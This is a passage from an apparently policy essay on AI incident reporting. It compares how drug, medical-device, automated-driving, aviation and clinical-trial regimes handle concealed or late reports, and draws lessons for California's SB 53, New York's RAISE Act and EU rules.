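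This low threshold leaves companies less room to argue that an event doesn't qualify. It also produces many reports of harm that the drugs didn't cause, so someone has to search them for patterns. The FDA publishes the reports, and outsiders have helped. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, describes one academic project, RADAR, that found side effects of cancer drugs and blood thinners that clinical trials and routine surveillance had missed.

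Drug companies still missed the deadline for about 10% of reports due within 15 days, and were more likely to be late with reports of deaths than with others, according to *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015).

A company can also fail to notice that it has anything to report. In 2012 British inspectors found about 80,000 reports that the Swiss company Roche had collected through a support programme for American patients but had never assessed as possible side effects. They included 15,161 deaths. Many of these patients may have died of the diseases they were taking the drugs for, but nobody could know until someone assessed the reports. The inspectors had to look at the company's own files to find this, because no analysis of the reports that Roche did send could have revealed it.

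AI companies could easily have the same problem, since many of them record complaints and bugs without calling them incidents. An AI regulator would need the power to inspect support tickets and internal logs, at least after a serious event.

### Medical devices and the reports left out of public view

Medical device manufacturers report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to MAUDE, an FDA database the public can search. From the late 1990s, the FDA let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports. This saved work for both them and the agency, but the summaries didn't appear in MAUDE.

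In 2016, MAUDE received 84 public reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the unpublished system. A surgeon who checked the public database would have thought staplers rarely failed. After Kaiser Health News exposed the gap in March 2019, the FDA ended the unpublished system and released its records of more than 5 million incidents. The FDA still accepts summaries of some malfunctions, but now puts them in the public database.

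The FDA was probably right to want fewer individual reports of a familiar fault, but it should have included the totals in the database that doctors used. Regulators who let AI developers report near misses as quarterly totals should publish those totals alongside the individual incidents.

Even without the exemption, MAUDE gives a poor picture of medical AI. Price (2026) notes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that manufacturers submit almost 97% of all device reports and that almost a third of reports are late, most of those by more than six months. A study of AI devices from 2010 to 2023 found that 98% of the reports concerned five devices, although the FDA has authorised more than 1,350. Those five may be unusually popular, or their makers may be unusually diligent about reporting. The reports don't show which, since most describe the problem only as a "malfunction".

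MAUDE also depends on someone noticing a failure. If an AI tool misses slightly more tumours in older patients than in younger ones, each missed tumour may look like bad luck, and nobody files a report. Hospitals could find such patterns by monitoring the tool's results over time, but Price points out that insurers rarely pay for this and that hospitals gain little from sharing what they find.

### Crashes involving automated driving

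The 2021 crash-reporting order from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, covers driver assistance as well as automated driving. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, compare the 42 crashes that NHTSA investigated between 2016 and 2021 with the 522 it recorded between July 2021 and May 2023. The order clearly produced reports of crashes that NHTSA would otherwise have missed. But the comparison exaggerates the order's effect, because NHTSA never investigated every crash it knew about, and more cars with these systems were on the road in the later period.

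Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Through 2025, Tesla routinely had all three redacted, while Waymo usually let the public read its accounts. A researcher would need the software version to tell whether an update had made the cars safer. But NHTSA labels each redaction in its public data, so anyone can count each company's redactions.

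Reports can also be untrue. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California's DMV said it learned about the dragging from another government agency. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and, in a separate criminal case, admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 fine. The suspension of its California permits hurt Cruise much more than these payments, which were small for a company that had been spending more than $1 billion a year.

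Each crash report to NHTSA gives both the date of the crash and the date of submission, which has helped the agency catch delays. In August 2025 it opened an audit of Tesla because the company had reported numerous crashes several months after they happened. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection.

The 2025 amendment extended the main deadline from one day to five. It also ended the duty to report driver-assistance crashes when the only reason to report was that a vehicle needed towing. Five days should produce better first reports, and the delay seems harmless when a single car is damaged. But NHTSA narrowed the duty while it was still having trouble getting complete and timely reports under the old one.

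NHTSA warns against using the data to rank companies. A car that automatically sends crash data to its maker will generate more reports than one whose maker has to wait for a customer to call. The order penalises companies for failing to report crashes they know about, but does little to make them find out about others.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached other airlines.

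The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential system for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA removes names before anyone else sees the reports. The FAA waives the penalty for a pilot who files within 10 days, provided the mistake was unintentional and did not involve a crime or an accident.

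NASA now receives roughly 100,000 aviation safety reports a year. They describe how mistakes happen in detail that no penalty could compel. They can't show how often mistakes happen, because pilots choose whether to report and those who fear punishment have an extra reason to do so.

Having plenty of reports doesn't ensure that anyone acts on them. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then searched data the government already held from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically.

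Aviation incident reporting works partly because it protects individuals. A pilot risks little by describing a mistake and may keep their licence by doing so. If an AI company had the same protection, it could report every embarrassing event to gain immunity and change nothing. Gailmard and colleagues propose protecting companies that report promptly, except in cases of misconduct or wilful negligence. It may be better to start with engineers, who could confidentially describe near misses to a body with no power to punish their employers.

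### Checking tests that companies choose themselves

The best-tested remedy for selective publication of results comes from medical research, where researchers must register a trial and name its main outcome before it starts. This means they can't measure 10 outcomes and present the best one as the one they had planned. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large American trials related to heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published afterwards. Other changes may have contributed, such as better treatment for the patients in comparison groups, but the size of the drop suggests that registration made a difference.

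Getting people to publish a trial's results is harder than getting them to register the trial. A 2007 US law requires the results of many trials within a year of completion. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that 41% of the trials it checked had met the deadline and 64% had reported results, on time or late. The government could have fined the sponsors who missed the deadline but had not fined anyone.

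An AI developer could likewise register its planned tests, the versions of the model it would try, the number of runs, and how it would choose the score to publish. If it then tried 27 versions and published the score of only one, readers would know about the other 26. SB 53 doesn't require this, and a developer could still run tests privately before registering. An independent evaluator could ask to see the logs, which would make private testing riskier.

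Registration doesn't help when a company has built its product to pass the test. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University measured exhaust from diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, although the model had passed the official laboratory test. Volkswagen's software detected the laboratory test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. Even a complete and accurate record of the test would have been misleading. The researchers caught the problem because they chose their own test conditions and didn't need the manufacturer's permission to drive the car.

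Evaluators of AI can do the same with any model on public sale, but they need the company's invitation for internal models, which leaves much to the company's discretion. Anthropic, for example, let METR work there but decided not to submit a later model to British testers.

### Who should report AI incidents?

Dixon and Frase propose combining mandatory reports of certain incidents from companies, voluntary reports of other events from companies and others, and a separate reporting channel for the public. Voluntary reporting alone leaves large gaps. New York's mandatory system for hospitals recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. New York's system also covered less serious events, but a 60-fold difference is hard to explain by that alone.

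Gailmard and colleagues also want a mix, but with a narrower duty to report. Companies would at first have to report only clearly defined, severe events, and the government could expand the list as it learned more. The researchers admit that this could favour speculative risks over existing ones such as bias.

Besides widening coverage, a mix of channels lets the regulator check reports from one against reports from another. If three customers describe the same dangerous failure and the developer has reported nothing, the regulator can ask the developer about it. California could develop such a system, since its portal accepts reports from both developers and the public.

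The current AI laws differ in who can read the reports and what happens to a company that breaks the rules:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads incident reports | State officials, who may share them with lawmakers and the federal government | State officials | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
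| What the public gets | An anonymised annual summary | An annual report from a new state office | No automatic access to reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Bans retaliation against staff who work on severe risks, and requires an anonymous internal channel | None of its own, but general state labour law applies | EU whistleblower law, and a confidential channel to the AI Office |

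California and New York have not yet published any official summaries, so outsiders can't tell whether any developer has sent California a report, or whether any such report was accurate.

Confidentiality is reasonable in the first days of an incident, when a report may be wrong or may describe a weakness that others could exploit. Keeping reports confidential for years is harder to justify. The experience with staplers suggests that if only officials can see the records, the people who need to know about a serious pattern can miss it. After a fixed delay, California could publish the date, type of harm and developer for each confirmed incident without revealing how to repeat it.

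The American penalties look too small to matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. For a company with €30 billion in annual turnover, the European maximum would be €900 million, hundreds of times larger than the American penalties. But Cruise's case suggests that losing permission to operate can be a stronger threat than a fine. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act creates a permit that the state could suspend.

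### People inside the company

Whistleblowers can expose false records that look correct to outsiders. Dinesh Thakur, a former manager at the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy, told American authorities that the company had fabricated test data. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in 2013 and agreed to pay $500 million, of which Thakur received about $48 million. Whistleblowing can be slow, and this case took about eight years, but no check of the data's format would have caught the fraud.

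SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also let them raise concerns anonymously and tell them each month what the company has done in response. But an engineer in another department who sees an alarming log may have to rely on California's more general protections. SB 53 gives whistleblowers no share of any penalty. Fines are capped at $1 million, so a share would be little compensation for a highly paid researcher who expected never to work in the industry again.

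### May rival companies compare notes?

Competition law can discourage companies from sharing failures with one another. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work need not wait for one.

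A description of a fault that one company has already fixed is much less likely to hurt customers than an agreement to delay products, provided that the description doesn't reveal prices or release dates. American competition authorities took this view of cybersecurity in 2014, advising that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to break the law. Similar guidance would probably be enough for AI incidents. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

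Companies could also send reports to a neutral body, as pilots do, instead of exchanging them directly. Gailmard and colleagues point to cybersecurity organisations that circulate warnings while protecting confidential business information. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended a centre of this kind for AI security threats.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

National rules leave a gap when an incident in one country involves a model from another. In November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact, an international agreement that would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Britain will seek support for it during its 2027 G20 presidency, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026).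 Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Burnham wants these principles to come before a dedicated British AI law.

Judging by the IHR, a promise to disclose will probably achieve little by itself. The compact would be stronger if governments could act on outside reports, ask one another questions with a deadline for answers, and warn other countries when a government refused to cooperate. Each government would also need domestic legal power to get answers from developers, since the logs usually belong to companies and officials can't share information they have no right to see. Britain may therefore need its domestic law sooner than Burnham's order of priorities implies.

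### Do broad mandates produce useful information?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that sweeping requirements would burden companies and collect unnecessary information. He also worried that reports could lead to lawsuits and preferred a focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities.

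The device database partly supports this objection, since thousands of entries that list only "malfunction" take time to file and provide very little information. A wide mandate can also be expensive. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA proposed rules in 2024 for reporting attacks on critical infrastructure, it expected them to cover about 316,000 organisations and cost $2.6 billion over 11 years. But SB 53's incident duty applies only to developers of frontier models, probably a few dozen companies at most, so the total cost should be far lower.

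Supporters of reporting have accepted much of the argument about scope. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, would require reports only of deaths, disruption to critical infrastructure and other severe events, and make reporting near misses voluntary. Stanford HAI adds that governments can build reporting systems in stages and don't necessarily need new agencies or massive spending. Supporters therefore disagree with Thierer less than the debate suggests, although purely voluntary reporting of near misses would probably leave large gaps.

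Lawsuits are the harder problem. Jeanmarie replied that a company with a record of reporting incidents and fixing their causes can show a court that it acted responsibly. That doesn't help a company that reported a danger and then ignored it. American law partly addresses this problem for transport accidents by barring the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages. Victims can still sue using the underlying facts. SB 53 appears to give incident reports no similar protection.

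Sean McGregor told Bloomberg Government that careful companies have a reason to want official statistics, because without them the public may blame the whole industry for harm done by its worst member. A careful developer gains from these statistics only if its competitors have to report too, which is an argument for mandatory rather than voluntary disclosure.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

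No single rule in these cases worked against every kind of concealment. The table gives the remedy with the best record against each, though for some the record is a single case:

| What the reporter does | Remedy with the best record | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reports an event that outsiders can see | Let the authority act on other sources and demand an answer | WHO's questions about Wuhan | The answer may be late or incomplete |
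| Never reports an event recorded only in its own files | Inspect the files | Roche's 80,000 unassessed reports | Inspectors are expensive and may come years later |
| Leaves out the most damaging fact | Compare accounts given to different authorities, and threaten the right to operate | Cruise | AI developers have no permit to lose in California or New York |
| Reports late | Record the dates of the event and the report, and audit the gaps | NHTSA's audit of Tesla | The company may claim that it found out late |
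| Redacts a report | Label each redaction and give the regulator the full text | NHTSA's crash data | The public still can't check the missing part |
| Moves routine failures into summaries | Publish the summaries beside the individual reports | Surgical staplers | Summaries lose detail |
| Argues that an event doesn't meet the definition | Require reports of suspected harm before anyone has proved the cause | Drug side effects | Many reports turn out to be irrelevant |
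| Publishes the best of many results | Make the tester register the plan first | Heart-disease trials | Many testers never post their results unless someone enforces the rule |
| Builds the product to pass a known test | Let independent testers choose the conditions | Volkswagen's diesel cars | Outsiders can't reach internal AI models without permission |
| Chooses a flattering comparison or wording | Give an outside reviewer the private figures and the right to disagree in public | METR's review of Anthropic | The company decides whether to allow the review |
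| Fabricates data | Protect and reward whistleblowers | Ranbaxy | Cases take years |
| Keeps near misses quiet | Offer individuals confidentiality and relief from penalties | Aviation Safety Reporting System | The reports can't show how common the problem is |
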